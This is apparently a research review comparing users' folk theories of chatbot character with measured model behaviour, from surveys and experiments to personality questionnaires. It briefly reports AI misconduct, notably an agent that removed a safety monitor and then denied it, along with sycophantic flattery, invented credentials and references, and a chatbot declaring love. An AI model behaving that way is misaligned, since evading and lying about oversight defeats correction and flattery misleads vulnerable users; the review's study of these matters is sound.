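# Folk theories of chatbot personality compared with measured model behaviour

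## Folk theories, chatbot character and how the two can be compared

Folk theories of chatbot personality are users' informal beliefs about what a chatbot is like, for example that it is honest, cold or on their side. Psychologists and computer scientists study these beliefs by interviewing and surveying users, while other researchers measure how the underlying language models behave. Comparing the two has practical value because people decide whether to act on a chatbot's answers partly based on its apparent character.

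Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for several weeks to sort out her taxes. Its replies are friendly, and twice, when she points out a mistake, it frankly admits the error at the start of its next reply. She comes to think of the chatbot as kind and candid, expects it to tell her when it is unsure, and stops checking the figures it gives her. Her reasoning has two steps, and either could fail. She infers candour from the way the chatbot writes, then predicts from that candour that it would warn her about a wrong figure, which she has never seen it do.

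Her case is invented and mild. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) collects real cases, including that of a Canadian corporate recruiter whom ChatGPT convinced in May 2025 that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical framework.

### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is a non-expert's informal explanation of how a system works or why it acts as it does. A mental model is the picture of a system in a person's head, used to predict what the system will do. The terms overlap, but people can usually state a folk theory, while a mental model may show only in what they expect the system to do.

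Both ideas come from the study of human thinking. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people reason by running small-scale models of the world in their heads. In the 1980s the anthropologist Willett Kempton reported that many Americans thought a thermostat worked like a gas pedal, so they turned the dial far up to heat the house faster. This theory is false, because an ordinary thermostat only switches the furnace on and off around a set temperature. But the house still gets warm, so nothing in daily life corrects the mistake.

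In the 2010s, researchers applied the idea of folk theories to social media by asking Facebook users why some friends' posts appeared in their feeds and others did not. Some users had not known that software selected the posts. Others had worked out theories, for instance that the feed showed more posts from the friends whose posts they commented on most, and had changed their habits to suit.

A chatbot gives its users far more to theorise from than a thermostat or a feed, because it replies in sentences and answers questions about itself. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* uses the term "Theory of Machine" for people's beliefs about how an intelligent system works, what it can do and how it might behave in future. The term is modelled on "theory of mind", psychologists' name for the ability to infer what other people think and feel. The article says these beliefs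 form quickly and with little effort. It also notes that users compare AI systems with each other, which most experiments overlook because they compare trust in an algorithm with trust in a person. A user who calls a chatbot honest is often comparing it with other chatbots.

### Why people read character into software

People read human traits such as comprehension and empathy into programs' output long before current chatbots existed. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It picked keywords out of what the user typed and turned them back as questions, or gave a stock prompt. Users began to attribute understanding and motives to it, which dismayed Weizenbaum. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, and it can persist even when users fully understand how the program works.

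Not everyone who talks this way believes what they say. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA, as if to protect the illusion, and the media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin has argued that long sessions with it turned into play. Roine and colleagues cite Janet Murray's related point that the therapy setting gave both the user and the program a role, and that people know how to act as a client. A user who calls a chatbot sweet may believe it or may be playing along, and the words alone do not show which.

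In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford made a stronger claim, which they called "computers are social actors". They argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while knowing that a computer has no feelings. Their best-known experiment tested politeness, and Heyselaar (2023) describes it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A desktop computer presented participants with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and then displayed praise for its own performance as a tutor. Ten participants rated the tutor on that same machine, and ten on an identical machine in the next room. People rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does, and the participants treated the computers the same way, giving an average rating of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the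 other.

In an experiment with 48 people, reported in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers a dominant or a submissive character. They concluded that a minimal set of cues, such as assertive wording, was enough to create a personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human one. If they are right, a user needs to read very little text before a chatbot seems to have a particular personality.

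Researchers dispute how far these results apply today. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants and found no difference (5.7 against 5.7). Her explanation is that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them and stop when it becomes ordinary. She acknowledges another possibility, that participants now assume all computers share data and were therefore polite on both machines. The scores fit this surprisingly well, since both are close to the original "polite" figure, though ratings made thirty years apart are a weak basis for comparison. For chatbots, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the social response should still appear, because the technology is still emerging and gives richer social cues than a desktop computer did. The richer cues are the better reason to expect that people will go on reading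 character into chatbots, because they will remain after the novelty fades.

None of this explains why one person does it more than another. The standard account is by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*. They define anthropomorphism as the tendency to give the behaviour of nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions, and they trace its strength to three factors:

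- Elicited agent knowledge: what a person knows about people comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in question. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, lists a human shape, a voice and gestures among the triggers. A text chatbot has fluent sentences in the first person.
- Effectance motivation: the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* adds that people reach for human intentions most readily when something is uncertain or hard to interpret, and few products are harder to interpret than a language model.
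- Sociality motivation: the wish for company, which is stronger in people who lack connection to others.

Two of these factors lie in the user, so a lonely person and a busy accountant can read identical replies and describe the chatbot's character differently. Disagreement among surveyed users therefore does not by itself show that the model behaves inconsistently.

### Where an assistant persona comes from

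Users imagine some of the character they see in a chatbot, but developers also shape it. The assistant persona is the manner and values that a developer trains or instructs a model to show.

Engineers first pretrain a network on a large body of text, including web pages, books and Wikipedia, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At this stage, the model can continue a text in almost any voice and has no settled voice of its own. Engineers then narrow this range in post-training. They tune the model on sample replies in the manner they want, then adjust it further towards the replies that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, observe that a model tuned in this way may have a default character, though it can still simulate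 many others.

Instructions and product settings also affect how a chatbot behaves. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. It can be a single line telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, or run to many pages, and a company can rewrite it overnight without retraining the model. Product settings include a memory of earlier chats and sometimes a choice of tone or software that sends easy questions to a smaller model.

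The conversation itself also affects how a chatbot comes across, because the model predicts each new word from all the text before it. Roine and colleagues trace this through a two-hour exchange from February 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and the chatbot of Microsoft's search engine Bing. At first the chatbot replied formally and called itself a search tool. When Roose asked how it felt about its rules, its style became emotional and almost childlike. After he wrote that he trusted and liked it, it declared its love for him. When he finally asked for help buying a rake, its replies became businesslike again. These changes happened without anyone retraining the model during the exchange. Roine and colleagues also argue that training for engagement taught chatbots to keep users in such storylines, but this is conjecture, since they closely read transcripts and leave the technical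 workings aside.

The clearest example of an intended character set down in writing is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes as its public account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the version of 29 October 2026, which rests on five values. OpenAI calls being faithful to what people intend the foundation. The other four are minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on, which is closer to conscientiousness than to tenderness. By default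 the model should approach questions objectively. A user may ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like to hear it.

OpenAI's Model Spec now puts less emphasis on friendliness. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version that set the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October version drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style follow what people prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the removal of "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious", and objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. If the new approach to style works as OpenAI intends, two people using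 the same model will increasingly see different styles, and each may assume that the style they see is the model's nature.

### Four things that go by the name of character

A claim such as "this chatbot is honest" can refer to any of four things, illustrated here with candour about uncertainty.

| | Where to find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended character | The developer's guidelines, training and system prompts | The developer wants the model to be open about what it does not know |
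| Attributed character | Users' beliefs about the chatbot's lasting traits | A user is sure that her chatbot would tell her if it were guessing |
| Self-report | The model's answers to questions about its own traits | On a questionnaire, the model marks "I admit when I am unsure" as very accurate |
| Measured behaviour | Behavioural evaluations, which score what a model does in set situations | The share of unanswerable questions to which the model replies that it does not know |

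People confuse one row with another without noticing. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is being honest with her, and feels reassured by the reply, has collected a self-report. Developers train models on how to talk about themselves, so the reply may match the intended character even if the model behaves differently elsewhere, and self-reports have other weaknesses as evidence. A model's behaviour can also differ from what its developer intended. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

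Much of the work on self-report borrows its vocabulary from human personality psychology, mainly the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and distress). Psychologists identified these traits by asking people to rate themselves and others on many trait words, then finding which ratings rose and fell together. Each trait is a scale that places a person relative to other people. The five traits only partly cover the user's concerns. Kindness falls mostly under agreeableness, but honesty has no scale of its own, and some psychologists add a sixth trait to cover it. A high agreeableness score would support the tax user's belief that her chatbot is kind, but it would not show whether the chatbot's figures are right.

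Philosophers also disagree about whether a chatbot has a character at all. Jonathan Birch holds that the lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate processing event, and ten replies may come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one copy. They count it as real if attributing beliefs and desires to it yields efficient, accurate and robust predictions of how the conversation will go, though they present this view as plausible rather than proven. Attributed and measured character can be compared without settling this dispute, because the comparison needs only testable predictions. A person who calls a chatbot candid expects certain behaviour from it, and a test can show whether that behaviour occurs.

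### What a fair comparison needs

The test has to measure the same trait that the belief is about. "Honest" can mean that a model does not assert what it internally represents as false, that it signals doubt, or that it delivers unwelcome news, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. For the tax user, the matching test is how often wrong figures come with a warning, which a plain accuracy score does not measure.

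The folk theory and the measurement also have to concern the same model version. ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models, so an opinion formed in spring and a test done in autumn may be about different systems. Surveys often record only the product's name.

The setting has to match as well. Researchers often send a model short, isolated questions, without the system prompt, memory or long history that a customer's conversation has. The Bing transcript shows how much a chatbot's behaviour can change within one conversation. A test made of single questions about garden tools would have recorded only a polite search assistant. If the trait, version or setting differs, users' impressions and test results may only appear to conflict, or may agree by chance.

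The comparison matters because it bears on reliance, which means acting on a model's output. Over-reliance means doing so when the output is wrong. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust follows the model's actual reliability, and researchers measure it in several ways. In-Mind describes a laboratory experiment in which participants estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. Seeing an explanation or being able to ask for one made participants rely more on the advice, and overall they gave it more weight than their own first estimates. They relied on it less when the wording of an explanation suggested that the advice might be poor.

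## What users say about the character of chatbots: interviews and surveys

Most of what researchers know about the character users attribute to chatbots comes from asking people. Interviews and focus groups show how people reason, but usually involve a few dozen participants at most. Polls reach thousands, but respondents can only choose from answers the pollster wrote. Some researchers have also run experiments to test how easily these beliefs change.

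### How people think chatbots work

Users' ideas about a chatbot's character are connected to their ideas about how it works. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus-group discussions among laypeople and found that their folk theories covered where chatbots get their knowledge, how they work, what characteristics they have, and what users expect of them. People built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used chatbots. Focus groups cannot show how common a theory is, and people in a group pick up ideas from one another.

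In an August 2025 poll, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. The largest group, 45%, chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the full data, which the pollsters published.

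The lookup theory affects the character people attribute to a chatbot. A person who thinks a chatbot retrieves its answers has no reason to expect it to make one up, and may take a confident reply as a sign that it found the right record. Mishra suspects this theory leads people to trust answers too much, but reports no figures that link the two. The theory was less wrong in 2025 than it would have been in 2022, because several chatbots could by then search the web before replying. Some people who chose the database answer may have been loosely describing that feature.

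Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database. Among all respondents, 51% knew that "hallucination" means that a chatbot makes things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Users and non-users were about equally likely to know the right meaning (49% and 52%). Using a chatbot apparently teaches people little about how it works. Kempton's thermostat owners were in a similar position, since their houses got warm whatever they believed about the dial.

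### The traits users name

Nikola Kovačević and colleagues collected users' own descriptions of a chatbot's personality in *The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2024). Over three weeks, 86 people talked with a chatbot built on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and supplied 147 descriptors. Another 425 people then rated these descriptors in an online survey, and the researchers grouped the ratings by the same method that produced the Big Five personality traits.

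The groups of descriptors overlapped with human personality models but did not match them. They also differed from the traits people see in voice assistants, where users care more about whether the assistant is useful and works properly. If people do not sort chatbots the way they sort each other, a Big Five profile of a chatbot may miss distinctions that matter to its users. The descriptors themselves are now of historical interest, because GPT-3 was far less capable and consistent than the models people use today.

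For the general population of users, the fullest list of traits comes from Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, a survey by Elon University of 500 US adults who use language models. Interviewed in January 2025, they said which traits the model they used most seemed to show:

| Trait or behaviour | Share of users who saw it |
|---|---|
| Acts in a confident way | 57% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 52% |
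| Acts like a good colleague | 45% |
| Shows a sense of humour | 32% |
| Expresses curiosity | 28% |
| Expresses empathy | 22% |
| Responds sarcastically | 17% |
| Is brusque or abrasive | 9% |
| Responds in a jealous way | 7% |

Most of these users had tried ChatGPT, and it was also the most used model, so the list largely describes ChatGPT as it was in early 2025. The questions were about how the model "seems" or "acts", so a person could agree that a chatbot seems curious without believing that it wants to know anything.

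Confidence tops the list, and a model can write confidently whether or not its answers are right. Of the same users, 70% said they were satisfied with the models' accuracy. Yet 23% said they had, at least sometimes, made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model, and 21% had felt manipulated. These figures do not show how often the same person reported both satisfaction and a bad experience.

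Rainie found that the traits users saw in models varied little by gender, age or income, but more by habits of use. Among people who regularly held spoken conversations with a model, 82% said it acted at least a little as if it understood them, compared with 53% of those who never spoke to one. A voice may make a model seem more understanding, but people who feel understood may also talk to it more. The regular talkers were also heavier users in general. They were more likely to report unpleasant traits too, such as brusqueness, anger and jealousy, so they seem to have read more character of every kind into the model, rather than just liking it better.

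Users also separate kinds of trustworthiness. Only 47% of Rainie's respondents were satisfied with the care that models take in following human ethics, well below the figure for accuracy. A spring 2026 poll of 1,099 US adults found a similar gap (YouGov, 2026). In that poll, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. These respondents included people who never use chatbots, and the question was about "artificial intelligence" in general. Still, both polls suggest that people don't form a single good or bad impression of a chatbot and derive everything else from it. The tax user in the earlier example, who moved from "kind" to "candid" to "reliable", made an inference that many people don't make when a pollster lists the qualities separately.

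Not everyone wants a chatbot with a pronounced character. According to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), nearly half of Americans prefer AI that efficiently solves technical problems to AI that mimics human conversation and empathy. However, the question made respondents choose between two things that current chatbots combine, and a preference stated in the abstract may change after a pleasant conversation with a chatbot.

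### What people think of particular products

People can base their opinions of a chatbot on the company that makes it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States about how chatbots share personal data. Each participant used Google's Gemini and ChatGPT to book a hotel with invented personal details, stopping just before completing the booking. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an add-on from Expedia. Participants then drew a diagram of where the information went and explained it aloud.

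The drawings fell into four mental models, which differed in the chatbot's role and in whether trust in the parent company carried over to it.

| Mental model | How the participant pictured the booking | Held for Gemini | Trust in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot does the work, exchanging data with Google | 4 people | Does not extend to the chatbot |
| Medium | The chatbot passes the request to Google, which does the work | 4 people | Extends to the chatbot |
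| Representation | The chatbot and Google are the same thing | 4 people | Is the same as trust in the chatbot |
| Agent | The chatbot deals directly with the booking service | 9 people | The company does not appear in the picture |

All 21 participants held the agent model for ChatGPT. They left its maker, OpenAI, out of their accounts of the data flow, and they trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini and worried about it less. This surprised Wang and colleagues, because people usually trust a company's own services more than add-ons from outside firms. The researchers acknowledge that Expedia's good reputation may have helped. Another likely reason is that participants already had opinions about Google. One man who thought of Gemini as Google refused to give it payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while a woman with the same mental model was willing to because she already knew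 the company.

The trust in these interviews concerned personal data. A person may believe Google will keep a credit card number safe and still doubt what Gemini tells her about medicine. But the interviews show one way a chatbot can acquire a reputation that is not based on its behaviour, and polling suggests this happens often. Ipsos (2026), in a national survey with the research organisation Epoch AI, asked 2,021 adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Verasight (2026), in its *June 2026 AI Survey*, asked 1,690 US adults which ones they had heard of.

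| Chatbot | Had heard of it (Verasight) | Had used it in the past week (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 31% |
| Gemini | 83% | 21% |
| Grok | 51% | 5% |
| Claude | 51% | 3% |

About three people have heard of ChatGPT for each one who used it in a given week, while for Claude the ratio is about seventeen to one. The figures come from two separate samples, and a one-week window leaves out occasional users, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Most people who have an opinion of Claude or Grok must have got it from news reports, acquaintances or what they think of the owners. Verasight listed Grok together with the name of Elon Musk, whose company makes it, so some respondents may have recognised his name rather than the chatbot's. "Use" can also mean more than chatting. When Ipsos asked 264 Gemini users how they had reached it, 39% said they had typed a question into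 a chat on its website or app. Google also shows AI-written answers above ordinary search results, where users have little conversation from which to infer a character.

Neither pollster asked whether people considered these chatbots honest, warm or politically slanted, but their figures help in weighing such opinions. ChatGPT's weekly users could call it honest from experience, while most of the general public could not judge Claude that way.

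### How users explain flattery and manipulation

People's theories about chatbots are easier to see when a chatbot behaves badly and they have to explain why. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) borrowed the term "dark patterns" from interface design, where it refers to tricks such as hidden opt-out buttons. They applied it to chatbot behaviour such as excessive flattery, invented credentials or unrequested advertising, whether or not anyone intended the effect. They then interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. The interviewers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that one of them was manipulative.

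Of the 34 participants, 31 objected when a role-play with a 14-year-old turned sexual, or when advice on bedroom lighting turned into product recommendations. Only 17 noticed anything wrong with excessive flattery, in which the chatbot gave an inflated estimate of the user's intelligence. Shi and colleagues put the overall recognition rate at 83%, but they also report that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, which is 68%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern. Both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, where no interviewer asks whether a reply feels deceptive.

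Many participants did not notice the flattery because they expected an assistant to be nice and took the praise for good manners. In one scenario, a user who has stopped taking medication describes a spiritual awakening, and the chatbot warmly congratulates them. One participant found this reply "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which recommended talking to a doctor. Of the 25 people who eventually recognised the flattery, eight still preferred the flattering reply, and one participant described such flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

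Some participants believed that the system's manipulative replies were attempts to persuade them. Others insisted that it was merely predicting text and had no aims. Still others said that it had no inner life but described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues argue that these folk theories affect how easily people can be influenced. In their view, people who see an intention to persuade may lower their guard as they would with a person, while those who see only text prediction may resist persuasion but overlook its subtler forms.

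The opposite is at least as plausible, because noticing that a salesman wants to persuade us usually makes us more careful. The interviews cannot settle this, because Shi and colleagues do not report how many people held each theory or test whether holding one affected any decision. Participants' ratings of their own understanding of AI were not consistently related to how much manipulation they spotted, which fits the Searchlight poll's finding that familiarity with chatbots brings little insight into them.

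The theories also changed from case to case. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company and eight blamed the model. When it made up academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. The same participants apparently saw the false licence as somebody's decision and the false references more as a fault in the machine. If so, people often put together a folk theory to explain a particular case, and a researcher who asks about only one kind of behaviour will get only one version.

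### Figures of speech and beliefs

Interviews are also hard to interpret because people lack neutral words for what chatbots do. People interviewed in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* had no clear vocabulary for how a chatbot processes information and produces language, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking". Engineers do the same. Someone who says that a chatbot "thought about" her question may hold a theory about its mind or may simply have no other verb, and the transcript does not show which. Some users' grief when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model suggests that not all such talk is figurative.

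Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). They explained subjective experience to participants and asked them to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that it clearly had none. Of the participants, 67% gave a rating above 1. People who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings, and those who gave higher ratings also credited it with more mental states of other kinds, such as emotions.

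The 67% figure counts everyone who did not rule out consciousness completely, so it would include anyone who thought it extremely unlikely that ChatGPT had experiences but could not exclude it. The link with use has two possible explanations. Long use may persuade people that a chatbot has experiences, or people who are inclined to think so may enjoy using it more.

### Changing what people believe

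Unlike surveys, experiments can separate cause from effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to one of four groups in November 2024. Three groups each watched a different video of less than five minutes, and the fourth watched none. The videos shared an introduction, conclusion, narrator and account of how language models learn from data. They differed in one section, which presented the models as machines with a certain mechanism, tools for certain tasks, or companions with intentions of their own. These three versions were based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings, its purpose, or its beliefs and desires.

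Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the ratings, while the group that watched no video gave about the same ratings as the machine and tool groups.

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
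| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five of the 40 capacities that the companion video mentioned. Viewers had therefore extended the idea to capacities the narrator never brought up, although some may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. The effect was modest, because even after the companion video, viewers rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale on average and so still mostly denied that language models have feelings or intentions.

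Watching any video made people more confident in their ratings. The tool video produced more trust in the models' output than the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). In this experiment, attributing more of a mind to a chatbot was not associated with trusting what it wrote.

In August 2025 the researchers ran a follow-up with 604 new participants to test whether the videos also affected reliance. After the video, participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot. Half of Theta's replies were wrong and half contradicted themselves, and the researchers varied the two faults independently. They measured reliance by how often a participant's answer agreed with Theta's.

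The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it made no measurable difference to reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. Reliance did depend on whether a reply contradicted itself, with agreement at 85% for consistent replies and 62% for inconsistent ones. Participants did not agree more often when Theta was right. People who had watched the machine video were the most sensitive to contradictions, which lowered their agreement from 87% to 57%.

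The video changed what people said about language models but not their overall use of the answers, so stated beliefs may be a poor guide to behaviour. However, the conditions may have hidden an effect. Chen and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer, which left them little to rely on except Theta's reply. Participants also had nothing at stake and no history with Theta, which had eight prewritten replies. A person deciding whether to follow medical advice from a chatbot that she has confided in for months is in a different position.

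Experience with the answers changed beliefs a little. Among companion-video viewers, those who had already worked through Theta's replies rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower than those who had not yet (5.41 against 5.83). The 2025 sample as a whole also rated cognitive capacities lower than the 2024 sample did, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. Greater familiarity with the technology may be one reason, though the researchers recruited the two samples somewhat differently.

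In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University asked 310 people to talk with a chatbot presented as a mental-health companion. They told each participant beforehand that the chatbot cared about their well-being, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Regardless of the description, some participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and others to a version of ELIZA.

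Of the participants told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it afterwards, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The last group may have been less convinced because the chatbot's polite replies contradicted what they had been told. People who believed that the chatbot cared also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective.

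The description also influenced the conversations. People who expected a caring chatbot wrote more positively as they went on, and the GPT-3 chatbot's replies became more positive in turn. The effect was weaker with ELIZA, whose replies followed fixed rules. A user who expects warmth from a modern chatbot can therefore help to produce it by writing warmly, while a user who expects a cold machine may get curt replies. Both then have transcripts that support their theories.

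## What models say about themselves: personality questionnaires

Users can ask a chatbot what it is like. Researchers do this systematically by giving language models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Most of the evidence since 2024 suggests that these self-reports, though easy to collect, seldom predict how the model behaves.

### How a model takes a personality test

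A personality inventory is a list of short statements, called items, that people rate by how well each one describes them, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) notes that researchers often give models the 44-item Big Five Inventory or a 300-item version of the NEO Personality Inventory.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses a procedure typical of careful work. Contreras presented each item in a new conversation, asked for a rating in a format that software could read, and repeated this 30 times per model. Repetition is necessary because a model chooses its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. A model's score on an item was the average of its 30 ratings, and its score on a trait was the average over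 all the items for that trait. Some items describe the opposite of the trait, so researchers reverse the ratings on those items. If a model rates "I am sometimes rude to others" a 2, it scores 6 − 2 = 4 on that item for agreeableness.

A personality questionnaire should be both reliable and valid. Take the item "I admit when I am unsure". It is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example if the model answers 5 on nearly every run and rates similar statements about candour just as highly. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a model answers 5 every time and then invents a reply to an unanswerable question, its rating is reliable but not valid.

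Researchers check validity in several ways. One, called convergent validity, is to see whether two questionnaires about the same trait give matching scores. Another, called criterion validity, is to compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as behaviour or observers' impressions. A chatbot's user needs criterion validity, because two questionnaires can give perfectly matching scores and both be wrong about how the model acts. Most studies express the match as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 means they share a quarter of it.

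### The case for the method

The main case for testing models this way comes from Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, who examined 18 models for a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) calls their method the first scientifically validated framework for testing a chatbot's personality. The team gave the models both inventories described above. According to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, earlier researchers often pasted in a whole questionnaire at once, which skewed the results because each answer built on the ones before it.

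Larger post-trained models gave reliable answers, while smaller models and those that were only pretrained were inconsistent. Contreras cites convergent correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 for the largest post-trained models. The team could also use prompts to set each trait at any of nine levels, and the changes carried over into writing tasks, according to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

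This is good evidence that a prompt can change how a model describes itself and how it writes. It is weaker evidence about a model that hasn't been given a part to play, because a model told to be extremely extraverted can follow that instruction in both the questionnaire and the writing task. Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can report being very agreeable but "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks".

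Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) summarises a study in which Sophie Körner and two colleagues compared seven models with 70 people. They used questionnaires and open questions in German, for instance about hopes for the future and behaviour under stress, and questioned each model ten times. Here too, the models gave fairly stable accounts of themselves, and they came out as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people.

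Körner's team then asked ten people to judge the writers' personalities from the texts alone. These raters scored the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait examined, especially emotional stability. A flattering self-description can therefore lead readers to see its writer in the same flattering way. The raters also correctly identified whether a person or a model had written the text in 83% of cases, though they mistook a model's text for a person's more often than the reverse. The study did not test how the models behaved, and several of the models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Orca 2, were long out of date when it was published.

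### What changes the answers

*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a 2026 review, calls reproducible, model-specific answer patterns the most robust finding in this research. The patterns recur when a researcher repeats the same test, but less reliably across different tests. One study in the review used a Myers-Briggs-type test, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or letters, and classed ChatGPT-3.5 as ENTJ and Grok as INFJ. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), which combined questionnaires with therapy-style interviews, classed ChatGPT as INTP and Grok as ENTJ. Grok was therefore classed as introverted and guided by feeling in the first study, but as extraverted and guided by thinking in the second. The model versions and tests differed, so each result may have been right for its own case, but users can't learn much about Grok in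 general from either.

The therapy-style study's own results conflict in a similar way. On a Big Five test, all three of its models (the third was Gemini) scored low on neuroticism by human standards. Yet the type test labelled ChatGPT and Gemini "turbulent", its term for people who are self-conscious and sensitive to stress, traits close to neuroticism. Gemini's type also changed with the prompt.

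Small changes to a single test can also change the results. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) found that models' answers depended on the order of the response options, which should make no difference. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) also judged these tests unreliable, and Contreras notes that rewording the prompt could give the same model an effectively opposite profile. Models also tend to agree with whatever they read. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (Dorner, Sühr and colleagues, 2023) found that models endorsed both an item and its opposite, which makes their answers hard to interpret in the way we interpret people's.

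Those studies used early models. Newer models answer much more consistently when the wording stays fixed, and in Contreras's 2026 data the scores hardly changed between batches of runs. Contreras also measured the same tendencies with short scenarios, in which the model chose one of four responses. The models' ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (r = −0.07). A model can therefore answer one form of a question very consistently and still show different tendencies when the form changes.

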